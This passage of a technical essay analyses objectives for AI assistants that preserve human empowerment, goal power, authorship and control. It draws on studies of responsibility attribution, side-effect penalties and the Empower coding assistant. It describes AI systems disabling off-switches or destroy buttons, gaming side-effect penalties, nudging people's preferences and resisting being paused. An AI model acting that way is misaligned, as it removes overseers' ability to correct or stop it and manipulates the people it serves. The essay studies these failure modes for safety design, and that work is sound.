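The large gap in the second row arose because weaker students trusted the stronger system too little. They would have done better by obeying the light every time, which means that much of their extra share came from bad decisions. A high share therefore means that the person affected the outcome, but not necessarily for the better. How responsible the students felt followed the same order as their measured share, but it depended more on how good they thought the system was than on how much they actually contributed.

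Onlookers may judge a person's responsibility quite differently from the measure. Douer and colleagues studied a dairy in which a sensor tells the control-room operator when a milk tank is empty and needs flushing with detergent. The alert is right 99.975% of the time, so even when the operator thinks the tank is still full, it is almost certainly empty, and checking delays production. The best policy is always to obey the alert, which gives the operator a share of 0. Douer and colleagues then told five people who worked there a story in which the operator obeyed a false alert and ruined about 2,000 litres of milk. The control-room operator among the five rated the operator's responsibility as low. The shift supervisor, the quality manager and the finance chief held the operator fully responsible, and a production worker largely agreed with them.

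Douer and colleagues regard the managers' view as a bias. But pressing the button was a but-for cause of the loss, with a degree of responsibility of 1, so the managers may have been applying a different measure or thinking about who is accountable for the loss. Evidence from five people at one factory isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five larger studies with British and American participants. The participants read stories in which a person and an AI both help hack bank accounts, and rated from 0 to 100 how far each caused the losses. When the person told the AI to make money by hacking, participants gave the person an average rating of 82 and the AI 62. When the person asked only for money and the AI decided to hack, the averages were 51 for the person and 80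 for the AI. When the AI also chose the goal, the averages were 48 and 78, which was not a significant difference.

In the first of these stories, participants thought the losses about equally unlikely without the person and without the AI, but still rated the person as more of a cause. Their ratings therefore depended on more than whether the losses would have happened without each party. Choosing the means seems to have mattered a great deal, which would be a problem for assistants that take a goal from the person and work out the rest. But the means were also criminal, and participants might have held the AI less responsible if it had chosen a lawful way to make money.

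Participants also held humans and AIs to different standards. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI asked for money and a person decided to hack, the person's average rating was 93 and the AI's was 27. That 27 was about half the rating a person had received for setting the goal. Adding a developer who had skipped safety tests to the scenario lowered the user's ratings but left the AI's largely unchanged.

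The last study described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. In the version where the person had asked only for money, the person's average rating fell from 51 to 25, although they had done the same thing. A designer who used such ratings to measure authorship could therefore change the score by describing the same system differently. All five studies concerned harm, so they don't show how people would divide credit for a good outcome.

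## Turning the measures into objectives

A designer who has a score for ability or causal responsibility must still decide how the AI should use it. The AI can maximise the score, keep it above a minimum while doing another job, or treat it as a condition of success. For example, a cleaning robot could use a score for the goal power of the people in a building. If the robot maximises the score, it goes around opening doors and may never clean. If it has to keep the score above a minimum, it cleans but must not leave its cart in front of a door. If the score is a condition of success, a room doesn't count as clean if someone was shut in while the robot cleaned it.

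The five candidate objectives below cover all three options. In the formulas, t counts time steps, γ is the discount factor, and each sum is averaged over all possible random outcomes.

1. *Capacity objective:* maximise Σ γᵗ E(sₜ). The AI increases people's empowerment E, whether or not anyone wants the extra options.
2. *Goal-power objective:* maximise Σ γᵗ W(sₜ). The AI increases the number of possible goals that people could attain, and how reliably they could attain them.
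3. *Autonomy-preservation objective:* maximise Σ γᵗ [R(sₜ, aₜ) − λ max(0, W(bₜ) − W(sₜ))]. The AI earns a reward R for its job and loses λ for every bit by which people's goal power falls below its value in a baseline state bₜ. A very large λ turns the penalty into a floor.
4. *Human-authorship objective:* maximise P(X and ρ ≥ θ). The AI succeeds only if X happens and people's causal responsibility for it, ρ, is at least θ.
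5. *Delegation objective:* maximise Σ γᵗ W(sₜ), provided that the AI does a task only while the person assigns it to the AI, and that C(sₜ, "I do the task") ≥ 1 − ε at every step. The AI keeps people's ability high, and they decide who acts and can change their minds.

The authorship and delegation formulas are sketches, and ρ could be any of the measures of causal responsibility.

### What maximising leads to

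The capacity and goal-power objectives differ on how many options people should have. Heitzig and Potham consider a robot that chooses the length of a menu. To maximise capacity, it makes the menu as long as possible. Under goal power there is a best length, because people make more mistakes as the menu grows. If people are m times as likely to pick the item they want as any other given item, the best length is about (m − 1)/(ζ − 1), where ζ is the exponent in goal power.

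With m = 20 and the usual exponent of 2, the best menu has 19 items, and the person gets what they want only about 53% of the time. On a menu of four they would get it 87% of the time, but their goal power would fall from 2.40 bits to 1.60. A designer who finds the larger menu too error-prone can raise the exponent. With an exponent of 4, the best menu has about six items and the person succeeds 80% of the time.

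Heitzig and Potham also don't want the robot to maximise without restraint, because their measure almost certainly misses some aspects of power. Their robot chooses its actions at random, but is more likely to choose better ones. It is 2^β times as likely to choose an action that is 1 bit better, and the designer sets β.

For several people, the objective combines their individual scores W as −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξW), where a higher ξ gives more protection to whoever has least. Suppose two people can each reach two rooms (1 bit each), or one can reach four rooms (2 bits) and the other only one (0 bits). A plain sum rates these arrangements equally, but with ξ = 1 this formula gives the first a score of 0 and the second −0.32. With ξ = 2, if four people have 1 bit each and one of them loses it, no gain to the other three can make up for the loss.

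### Choosing a baseline

A preservation objective needs a standard for what counts as a loss, and the choice of standard matters most when a person's ability is already falling. Suppose all four doors in the hall start clear, but damp is swelling them, so one more sticks every hour. The person's goal power starts at 2 bits. The AI's job is to tidy the hall, and the table shows the situation after two hours.

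| What the AI does | Rooms within reach | Goal power | Shortfall from the starting state | Shortfall from inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Frees one stuck door | 3 | 1.58 bits | 0.42 bits | 0 |
| Frees both stuck doors | 4 | 2 bits | 0 | 0 |
| Leaves furniture against a clear door | 1 | 0 bits | 2 bits | 1 bit |

If the baseline is the *starting state*, the AI has a shortfall of 1 bit even if it never moves, so it has a reason to counteract the damp. The objective then requires it to help, but only up to the original level. If the baseline is *inaction*, meaning what would have happened had the AI done nothing, the AI is penalized only for the door it blocked. But this baseline protects less and less as time passes. After four hours the damp would have closed every door anyway, so the AI could block any door without penalty.

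Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) showed in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* that a starting-state baseline can give an AI a reason to prevent or undo changes people make themselves. In one simulation, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person, who will eat it if the AI does nothing. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so two of the three penalties they tested led the AI to take the dish off the belt. In the hall, if the person nailed door C shut to keep out a draught, the AI would have a reason to pull out the nails.

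With the inaction baseline, the AI left the sushi alone, but the baseline caused a problem in another world, where the AI earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt. Under several versions of the penalty, it lifted the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt, because the penalty compared the outcome with inaction, which would have left the vase broken. A penalty on lost human ability would similarly let an AI free a swollen door and block it again an hour later, since the person would be no worse off than if the AI had done nothing.

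The *stepwise inaction* baseline closes this loophole by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step only. Blocking the freed door then reduces the rooms within reach from three to two, a loss of 0.58 bits. But looking one step ahead is not enough when harm takes time to appear. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes an AI that will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. If it disables the switch on the first step, the penalty is only 1, because it could still have done so on the second. If the comparison were with being shut down, the penalty would be 1/(1 − γ), or 250 for the paper's γ of 0.996. The paper's remedy is to simulate several steps of inaction after the action and after doing nothing, then compare the results.

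Even then, doing nothing can be a poor baseline. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an AI driving along a winding road. If it did nothing, the car would crash, so it incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Similarly, someone who depends on the asking assistant in the four-room example would reach no room if it did nothing, so under an inaction baseline the assistant could refuse to go to three of the four rooms without any shortfall.

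### Whose ability the penalties measure

Turner and colleagues designed *attainable utility preservation* for an AI whose reward may be wrong. The AI maximises

R(s, a) − λ Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

where ∅ is doing nothing and Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the AI could expect after action a if its reward function were the i-th on a list. The list can be random. In a small grid where the AI could wedge a crate permanently into a corner, five random reward functions were enough to prevent this. A wedged crate gets in the way of many different aims, so a random list is likely to include some of them.

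Krakovna and colleagues' *relative reachability* penalty is based on states instead of rewards. It averages, over all possible states, the loss in how easily the AI could reach each one compared with the baseline. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) uses a related idea, rewarding the AI for staying able to do tasks it may receive later.

All three concern what the AI can do. Heitzig and Potham make this point about attainable utility and reachability, and it matters a great deal when the AI is stronger than the person. A robot that stacks heavy boxes in front of four doors loses almost nothing, because it can move them away again, but a person who can't move them loses access to all four rooms.

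Whether to penalise gains in ability as well as losses depends on whether the AI's ability or the person's is measured. Turner and colleagues penalise both for the AI, because an AI that avoids shutdown keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost. In Krakovna and colleagues' tests with the inaction baseline, versions that penalised only losses disabled the off-switch. But disabling the off-switch takes an ability away from the person, so a penalty on human losses alone discourages it, as long as "the AI is off" is among the goals that the measure covers. Penalising the person's gains as well would only discourage the AI from helping.

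The total score can also hide a swap. Krakovna and colleagues point out that empowerment may stay the same when one reachable state replaces another. If an AI blocks room B and frees room C, the person still has the same number of bits, which is no comfort if they wanted B. The remedy is to add up the losses goal by goal:

Σ max(0, C(b, g) − C(s, g)), summed over all goals g.

Blocking B then counts as a full loss, whatever else the AI has opened.

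*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) proposes a penalty of this kind for the benefit of others. The AI finishes its task before other agents use the world, and it receives a bonus of Σ P(V) min(V(s), V(s₀)), where V is a possible value function for someone else, P(V) is its probability, s is the state the AI leaves behind and s₀ is the starting state. Suppose room A is stuck, the other three are open, and the next person is equally likely to want any of the four. Leaving the rooms as they are scores 3/4. Freeing A and blocking B scores only 2/4, because the bonus counts the loss of B but not the improvement to A.

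Someone still has to set λ, the weight of the penalty. In Turner and colleagues' grids, reaching the goal ended the episode and so removed every other ability, which made the reward for finishing 1 − λ. When λ was above 1, the AI never finished. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts λ while the system runs, which gives a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

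### Agency as an aim of its own

In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue that an AI that does what people want won't preserve their agency without a separate term for it, even though most people want to keep their agency. An AI trained to recommend actions that people approve of can succeed by finding better actions, or by changing what people want into something easier to provide. If people don't notice this change, their approval won't reflect the loss of agency. They may not notice because feeling in control is different from being in control, and psychologists can produce one without the other.

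Mitelut and colleagues therefore add a term to expected approval. This term sums the values of the person's goals, each of which depends on how much the goal contributes to well-being and how attainable it is. If an action lowers a goal's value from the previous step, the formula multiplies the lowered value by a penalty factor ζ (unrelated to the exponent in goal power). They intend this to allow penalties too large for any economic gain to outweigh.

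As written, the formula doesn't do that. A large penalty requires a negative ζ, say −10. If a goal's value falls from 1 to 0.5, it contributes −5. But if it falls to 0, it contributes −10 × 0 = 0, so the AI scores higher by destroying a goal than by weakening it. Multiplying ζ by the size of the drop, rather than by the value that remains, would fix this.

Their simulations show that even a small influence on people's wants could matter. A simulated person chooses repeatedly among four actions that yield the same number of points on average. One always gives 1 point, for example, while another gives 100 points with a probability of 1%. An AI that only watches and estimates the actions' values ranks each action first between 18% and 31% of the time. The next simulation has no AI, and the value the person places on each action drifts at random. Over 10,000 choices, the person picks all four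 about equally often.

Then an AI recommends whichever action it thinks the person values most, and each recommendation slightly raises that value. The nudge is 1/200 the size of the random changes, yet the person ends up choosing a single action nearly all the time. Independent random changes partly cancel, so over 10,000 steps they typically add up to about 100 times the size of one change. The nudges all go in the same direction, so they add up to 50 times the size of one random change. An AI that knows only the person's original values causes the same decline more slowly. A fixed limit on how far the AI may shift values prevents it, a result Mitelut and colleagues themselves call trivial.

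The simulation assumes that recommendations change what people want, so it can't show that they do. In the simulation, the person can still take any of the four actions with the same chance of success as before, so neither their empowerment nor their goal power has fallen. A preservation objective based on those measures would therefore not account for the harm. Effective empowerment would reflect the harm, because this measure falls as the person's choices become predictable.

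Mitelut and colleagues accept that their proposal doesn't make an AI pursue its goals faithfully. They also accept that computing everyone's future agency may be impossible, and suggest checking actions against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights instead. They concede that these checks would slow AI down, but reply that people constantly make such judgements about one another. They answer the objection that AI can't rewrite basic drives by arguing that hunger may be fixed but a taste for particular food isn't, and that AI may work on whichever wants are easiest to change.

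The most serious objection is that giving up agency may be a fair exchange for safety and comfort, much as people already accept laws. Mitelut and colleagues ask who would have the right to make that exchange for everyone, and whether handing over nearly all control could be safe. Their position still allows people to hand over particular tasks. The main disagreement with those who would rely on approval is whether people notice losing control. If they reliably do, their disapproval already protects against that loss, and the separate term is unnecessary.

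### Requiring authorship

A human-authorship objective can have a fixed or an open target. A *fixed target* specifies the outcome, as in "people bring about X". An *open target* requires people to bring about whatever happens, or in symbols, ρ(Z) ≥ θ for every outcome Z. Taken literally, this would make the AI responsible for preventing storms, because people don't bring them about. Z should therefore cover only outcomes that the AI's conduct affects.

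Suppose X is "the person is in room B". An AI with this fixed target gains by talking someone who wants room A into walking to B. With an open target it has no reason to, because a walk to A is just as good. But an open target also gives the AI no reason to help, because an assistant that does nothing satisfies it even while the person is stuck in the hall. A designer therefore has to combine an open target with another objective, such as goal power. The designer could also let the person fill in X. Then the designer no longer chooses the outcome, but the AI has to learn what the person wants.

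How success and responsibility are combined also matters. The formula in the list uses a hard condition, but an AI could instead maximise the product of the two. Suppose the way to room B has three equal stretches, and the person tires easily. The assistant can carry them over some of the stretches, and ρ is the share of the way that the person walks.

| Stretches carried | Chance of arriving | Share walked | Product |
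|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Maximising the product means carrying the person over one stretch. A hard condition of ρ ≥ 0.5 gives the same answer, but ρ ≥ 0.9 rules out any carrying and leaves the person with an even chance of failing. The product avoids such abrupt changes, but it lets the AI reduce the person's share whenever the chance of success rises enough to compensate. For example, the AI may halve the share if doing so more than doubles the chance of arriving.

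The AI should multiply success by share within each case before averaging. Otherwise, an assistant could leave the person to walk and fail on half of all trips, carry them on the other half, and still score 0.25. Average success and average share would both be 0.5, although the person never reached a room on foot.

None of the trained assistants described so far had an authorship term in its reward. Du and colleagues, Myers and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues rewarded ability, influence or success, so their experiments don't show what an AI would do to raise ρ. It might learn to manipulate the estimate of ρ. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that rewarding a system on its own measurement corrupts the measurement, so they would use their estimate from logs to monitor an assistant, not to train it.

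### Letting the person decide who acts

The delegation objective doesn't specify how much the person should do. Someone can assign the driving to the AI today and take it back tomorrow, or halfway through the journey. The condition on C requires that they would almost certainly succeed if they tried to take it back, so they need both a way to give the instruction and enough remaining skill to drive.

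Maximising goal power alone doesn't ensure that people can take back control. Heitzig and Potham analyse a robot that can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. For most settings, it disables the destroy button, because destruction would end its help for good. It leaves the pause button working unless it expects people to press either button too often, or its help adds too much to their power. The robot therefore has more reason to stop people pausing it when they rely on it more. This is why the delegation objective makes being able to take back control a condition instead of one goal among many. To reduce reliance, Heitzig and Potham suggest having the robot plan as if it might at any time start acting randomly or even minimising people's power.

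Goal power does lead to some useful behaviour. A robot with this objective asks for confirmation when people may give an order by mistake. If people err 10% of the time and each step of delay lowers the discounted chance of success by 1%, the paper's formula puts that chance at 0.89 when the robot obeys at once and 0.96 when it asks for one confirmation. A second confirmation lowers it slightly, because the added delay outweighs the reduction in errors. The robot also makes binding commitments about how it will respond to orders, because people can plan better when they know what it will do. It could, for example, commit to handing a task back on request.

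Training is a further obstacle, since an AI rewarded for finishing a task loses reward whenever someone takes the task away. *Corrigibility Transformation* replaces that reward with one based on how well each action would have served the original goal if the AI had rejected all changes to it. The AI then gains no reward by preventing a change. In navigation puzzles and on language models that write code, systems trained this way accepted shutdown and new goals, and still performed well when nobody intervened. Those tests concern people's control over the AI, but whether a person can pick up a half-finished task also depends on the state the AI leaves it in.

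## Testing whether the AI ends up doing everything

An AI can pursue any of the five objectives faithfully and still leave people with little to do. In the four-room example, the person would walk to a room every time if the assistant cleared the doors, so an assistant that carries them there instead is substituting for them. The example tests whether an objective gives the AI any reason not to carry them.

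### Four routes to substitution

An assistant can end up making every trip in four ways:

1. *Obeying every command.* The asking assistant carries the person wherever they say.
2. *Acting on a prediction.* The guessing assistant carries the person to the room that the records point to, whatever they do.
3. *Acting first and leaving an undo button.* An undo assistant carries the person to the room in the records. If they press a button there, it asks where they want to be and takes them there in one more step. (For this assistant, the case has to stay open after the first room.)
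4. *Asking for empty approval.* An approval assistant names the room in the records and waits for a yes. After a no it names another room, until only one is left. The approval is empty if the person says yes to whatever it names.

In the table, a capacity or goal-power objective allows a route if the assistant that takes it scores at least as well as the clearing assistant. An autonomy-preservation objective allows a route that incurs no penalty, and the other objectives allow a route that meets their conditions. Human authorship has three rows because the result depends on how causal responsibility is measured. Its threshold is 0.5.

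| Objective | Obeying | Predicting | Acting first, with undo | Empty approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Allows: any room is reachable | Blocks: actions change nothing | Allows: any room is reachable | Allows: the person could refuse |
| Goal power | Allows: faster than walking | Blocks: only one goal is attainable | Allows, if the person would use the button | Blocks, if the AI knows that the person never refuses |
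| Autonomy preservation | Allows: ability doesn't fall | Allows, if the person was stuck before | Allows: ability doesn't fall | Allows, if the person was stuck before |
| Authorship, by steps | Blocks: share of 0 | Blocks: share of 0 | Blocks: share of 0 | Blocks: share of 0 |
| Authorship, by degree of responsibility | Allows: degree of 1 | Blocks: degree of 0 | Allows: silence has a degree of 1 | Allows: the yes has a degree of 1 |
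| Authorship, by share of uncertainty | Allows: share of 1 | Blocks: share of 0 | Blocks: share of 0.31 | Blocks: share of 0 |
| Delegation | Allows, once the doors are clear | Blocks: nobody assigned the task | Blocks: it acts before anyone assigns the task | Allows, if any yes counts as assigning |

Only authorship by steps rules out obedience, because under it the robot carries nobody, including a person who finds walking painful. Under the other objectives, giving a command counts as enough control. Heitzig and Potham describe an extreme case in an appendix. Before a task starts, the robot labels a few buttons with plans of its own, and pressing a button binds it to that plan. To maximise goal power, the robot picks the plans that together best serve the person's possible goals. With four buttons in the four-room example, the plans would be to carry the person to A, B, C or D, and the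 person would press one button per trip.

Whether this much obedience is a fault depends on what the person still contributes. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' paper comparing the measures of ability is a real example. According to its statement on AI use, the research questions and candidate results came from a long exchange between one author and Claude, Anthropic's language model. The author decided which lines of inquiry to follow and which results to keep. Claude then drafted the text, did the derivations, and wrote the code and tables, while the author steered the revisions and later reworked the prose. The list of contributions nevertheless credits Ruiz-Serra with leading the formal analysis and the original draft.

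Counting steps would give Claude most of the authorship. On Cao's account, the authors can claim the paper if they can defend it, and they do take full responsibility for it. The delegation objective also requires that they could have done the derivations without Claude, which the statement does not establish.

Most of the objectives stop the AI from acting on a prediction of what the person wants, but autonomy preservation doesn't when the person starts with no ability to lose. In the four-room example, boxes block every door, so even the guessing assistant takes nothing away by carrying the person to room B against their will. If the doors had started clear, the person would have lost access to three rooms. Heitzig and Potham sketch a related objective, in which the AI serves its current user but may take only actions that don't lower long-term human power overall. That AI could make every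 trip for the user, as long as the user's options stayed open.

The undo assistant shows how hard it is to set a threshold for authorship. A person who never presses the button has a degree of responsibility of 1, because that measure fully credits omissions. Their share of uncertainty is only 0.31, but someone who walks unaided while the records are on file has the same share, because the records predict the final room equally well in both cases. Any threshold that blocks the undo assistant therefore also blocks walking unaided. Shuffling the records would raise the walker's share to 1, but it would also raise the share to 1 for someone using the undo assistant, because they would press the button after every wrong guess and still end up in the right room.

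The delegation objective is vulnerable to empty approval. If clicking "yes" counts as assigning a task, the AI can propose every task itself and have the person click "yes" each time. Goal power does better here, provided the AI's model of the person is accurate, because it gives the AI no reason to ask for a confirmation that only adds delay and never changes the result. Heitzig and Potham's robot asks for confirmation to catch mistakes, and if people err only 1% of the time instead of 10%, obeying immediately scores higher under the paper's formula.

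A robot that knew the person says yes to everything would do better to ask an open question, such as "Which room?", that can't be answered with a yes. A designer could similarly change the delegation objective to require the person to name a task before the AI may do it. The AI could then no longer end up doing everything through empty approval, but it still could through obedience.

### Why goal power can favour carrying

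Without discounting, the asking and clearing assistants both score 2 bits of goal power. A discount breaks the tie in favour of carrying, because carrying is faster. With a discount of 0.9 per step, the person's chance of attaining a goal counts as 0.9 if it takes one step, 0.81 if it takes two and 0.729 if it takes three. With an exponent of 2, the scores are as follows, where the records point to room B:

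| Assistant | Steps to B | Steps to A, C or D | Sum of squares | Goal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking | 1 | 1 | 4 × 0.81 = 3.24 | 1.70 bits |
| Guessing, with undo | 1 | 2 | 0.81 + 3 × 0.656 = 2.78 | 1.47 bits |
| Clearing | 3 | 3 | 4 × 0.531 = 2.13 | 1.09 bits |

The assistant that leaves the walking to the person comes last, even behind one that acts before it knows what they want. Each step saved on the way to every room adds about 0.30 bits, and the formula subtracts nothing for the loss of the walk. A milder discount narrows the gaps but never reverses the order. At 0.99 per step, the asking assistant leads the clearing one by only 0.06 bits. Heitzig and Potham's axioms require some discount, because a goal the person has yet to reach must count for less than one already attained. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues allow the discount to be left out, and then all three assistants tie.

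So a goal-power robot that can open a door but can't carry anyone will open the door and get out of the way. If it could also carry people, getting out of the way would lower its score by 0.61 bits.

The undo assistant's score is correct only if people press the button whenever the guess is wrong. If they do so only half the time, because they don't notice or can't be bothered, the chance for each of the other rooms falls from 0.81 to 0.405. Goal power then falls to 0.38 bits, well below the clearing assistant's 1.09. The undo assistant scores higher only if people correct more than about 82% of wrong guesses. A robot that overestimates how often people will correct it would therefore act first when it should have cleared the doors.

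Adding the four goals of reaching a room on foot raises the clearing assistant's score to 2.09 bits and leaves the asking assistant's at 1.70. An assistant that both clears the doors and offers to carry people scores highest, at 2.42. It lets the person walk or ride, and it is probably the one most people would want. But if the person rides every time, the AI still does everything, and its score doesn't fall.

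### Planning for the AI's own failure

An assistant that leaves the boxes in place and carries everyone also leaves people helpless if it breaks down. Heitzig and Potham propose making the robot plan as if it might fail or turn hostile, whether or not that is likely, and they describe two versions of this.

In the milder version, the designer gives the robot a model of the world in which it has some probability of breaking down at each step, for a while or for good. The designer wants this probability to be greater than 1 − γᵣ, where γᵣ is the robot's discount factor for people's future power. If γᵣ is 0.99, the robot expects to break down within 100 steps on average, which is soon enough to affect its plans.

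To see the effect, suppose there is a 10% chance that the assistant breaks down after any clearing but before the trip:

| Assistant | Discounted chance for each room | Goal power |
|---|---|---|
| Carries on request, leaves the boxes | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 1.39 bits |
| Clears the doors, never carries | 0.729 | 1.09 bits |
| Clears the doors and carries on request | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.729 = 0.883 | 1.64 bits |

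With no chance of failure, the first and third assistants would tie at 1.70 bits. The robot has a reason to move the boxes only if there is some chance of failure, however small. Once it moves them, the person can get to every room without the assistant, which answers much of Pettit's worry about depending on somebody's goodwill.

But the assistant that clears the doors and then stands back still scores lowest. A robot that plans for its own failure has a reason to leave people a way to manage without it, but no reason to let them do so before it fails. It may also overestimate how well they would manage, unless its model accounts for people losing skills they don't practise.

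The stronger version adds the possibility that the robot becomes permanently corrupt. The calculation reverses the sign of human power from that point on, so the robot plans for a successor that would try to reduce human power. Clearing the doors does little to protect people from a hostile robot that can put the boxes back. The robot therefore has a reason to move the boxes out of its own reach, or to leave people a means of stopping it. That reason would weigh against its tendency to disable the button that destroys it, but Heitzig and Potham don't work out which would outweigh the other. They give no proof or simulation for either version, and say only that planning for a breakdown "should prevent" too much dependence.

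### Leaving the real choices to the person

Even an assistant that plans for failure has to decide which parts of a task to leave to the person while everything is working. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called Empower for assistants that suggest code as someone types. Programmers often accept a long suggestion and then have to repair the part that rests on a wrong assumption. With Empower, the assistant writes the predictable code and stops where the programmer has a real choice.

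The training needs only finished programs, with no ratings or other feedback. A language model reads and writes text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and the method works as follows:

1. Take a finished program and cut it at a random point.
2. Ask a language model, the *predictor*, how likely it finds the text that actually came after the cut. Do this for the first token, then the first two, and so on.
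3. Keep the longest stretch for which −log₂ of its probability is below a threshold η.
4. Train the assistant to write that stretch when it sees the text before the cut, and then stop.

The threshold η applies to the whole stretch, so each uncertain token uses up part of it. In the simulations, η was 0.32 bits, so the predictor had to give the stretch a probability of at least 80%. In the study with people, η was 4 bits, so a stretch could count as "predictable" even if the predictor gave it a probability of only about 6%.

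A person's effective empowerment when about to write a token is the mutual information between that token and the later text, which can't exceed the token's entropy. If the predictor assigns nearly all the probability to one token, writing it gives the person almost no influence by this measure, so the assistant may as well write it.

The inequality doesn't hold in reverse, because a token can be hard to predict and still make no difference, like the name of a temporary variable. Predictable tokens can also matter a great deal. If nearly everyone solves a problem with the same method, the predictor will give that method a high probability, and the assistant may write it for a programmer who would have chosen another. Empower detects where people's text varies, which is not always where a choice is important.

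### What the simulated programmers showed

Ellis and colleagues trained three small language models as assistants, using attempts at 4,138 competition problems. A larger language model, Gemma-3-27B, wrote all the attempts in place of a human and then played the programmer on 554 new problems. In each of up to 50 rounds, it accepted or rejected an assistant's suggestion and added up to 10 tokens of its own. The study compared the trained assistants with untrained models, some with a cap on the length of their suggestions, and with models trained to write the next 10 or 20 tokens regardless of how predictable they were. The table shows the share of problems solved.

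| Assistant model | With Empower | Best comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 10.1% |

With a different model as the programmer, Empower again came first, but for Qwen3-8B the lead was only 21.8% to 19.8%, about the size of the standard error. The abstract of the 2025 version reports an average gain of 192% over a trained comparison assistant. The detailed results don't support this figure. Over the assistants trained on the next 20 tokens, the gain averages about 117% with one simulated programmer and 98% with the other, and only one pairing comes close to 192%. The abstract of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, the version for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, omits the figure.

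These results concern the ability to attain one given goal. A programmer solved more problems with this assistant than with the others, but the comparisons didn't include a programmer working alone, so they don't show how much any of the assistants helped.

They are less informative about authorship. The simulated programmer was instructed to accept any useful, bug-free suggestion and never to reject one for being minor, so the simulation included no preference for writing code oneself. One of the scores even penalises the programmer's writing. It multiplies each success by 0.999 raised to the power of (0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written). A correct program of 200 tokens scores 0.90 if the programmer typed all of it, and 0.98 if the programmer only read and accepted it. An assistant trained to maximise this score would therefore do better by taking over the typing.

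### What the 18 participants showed

Ellis and colleagues also ran a study with 18 people. Each person worked on one of two Python problems, one of which was to track a player walking around a grid with lava. They had 25 minutes without help, then 15 minutes with each of two assistants in random order. One assistant was Llama-3.1-8B trained with Empower. The other was the same model without that training, with its suggestions capped at 20 tokens each. Neither the participants nor the researcher knew which assistant was which.

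| | Empower | Untrained, capped |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per participant | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Fourteen of the 18 participants preferred Empower. The reported p-value of 0.015 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.03. 61% of participants also found Empower's suggestions more relevant, but that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.24).

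People may have liked Empower because it did the easy parts and left them "the interesting work", as the conference version's summary for general readers suggests. But Empower also interrupted them less often and made shorter suggestions, which could also explain why they liked it. To separate the two explanations, the study would have needed a third assistant whose suggestions were as few and as short as Empower's but stopped at arbitrary points.

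Ellis and colleagues do not report how many participants solved their problem with each assistant, or how much of the final programs the participants wrote. As a rough estimate, each participant accepted about 730 characters from Empower and 1,690 from the other assistant, assuming the accepted suggestions were of average length. Participants therefore probably wrote more of their programs themselves with Empower, though its training does not directly reward this.

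Participants also accepted fewer than one suggestion in ten, so pressing the key to accept a line was meaningful approval. Ellis and colleagues expect the method to extend to assistants that foresee a person's next action and "take the action automatically". Such an assistant would act on its prediction without waiting for the person to press a key.

### When the predictor improves

Empower's stopping point depends on how good the predictor is. Ellis and colleagues don't test what happens as prediction improves, so what follows is an inference from their rule.

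With an illustrative threshold of 3 bits, the assistant can write 19 tokens that each have a probability of 0.9 before it has to stop, because each uses log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.152 bits. If a better predictor gives each token a probability of 0.99, each uses about 0.0145 bits and the assistant writes 206. At 0.999 it writes 2,078, which is several pages. The person may have as much to decide as before, because only the predictor has changed. With a perfect predictor, tokens use no bits and the assistant never stops.

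By most of the measures, a fully predictable author writes nothing, because they carry out none of the steps, and their share of the uncertainty and their effective empowerment are both 0. But accepting the AI's text is a but-for cause of the result, and they can still reject the text and type something else. Their capacity is therefore intact, so an objective based on capacity would not penalize this outcome.

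Even if the text is exactly what the person would have written, and so arguably theirs, it may fail Pettit's test of decisive preference, because a predictor works from what they have written before. If they had changed their mind overnight, the predictor would have produced the same draft, and their new view could have changed the text only if they noticed the mismatch while reading. How much they still author therefore depends on how carefully they read, and careful reading is hard to keep up when the draft is nearly always right.

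People also often find out what they think by trying to put it into words. If a perfect predictor wrote the text for them, the text would contain the same conclusions, but they would not have worked those conclusions out themselves and might be unable to defend them. This matters a great deal for a novel or a legal judgment, but hardly at all for the routine parts of a program.

Ellis and colleagues' set-up limits how much the assistant writes in one way. They gave the predictor the program so far, but not the problem that the programmer was solving. With the problem included, much more of the solution would have been predictable, and the assistant would have learned to write longer stretches of it. So the assistant left part of the work to the programmer because the predictor lacked information, and that part would shrink if a later version gave the predictor the programmer's notes, messages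 and earlier projects.

A fixed limit on the length of suggestions doesn't weaken as prediction improves, but it cuts off routine lists as well as design decisions. The person could instead mark the parts they want to write themselves, and the assistant wouldn't write those even if it could predict them well. For everything else, stopping at the first unpredictable token may be good enough.

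## Testing for paternalism

Using an option often leaves a person with fewer options. Someone who spends their savings can't spend them again, and someone who boards a ship can't get off until it docks. An assistant that protects people's options may therefore obstruct anyone who tries to use one. An assistant that protects authorship may instead obstruct people who want help.

### The one-way room

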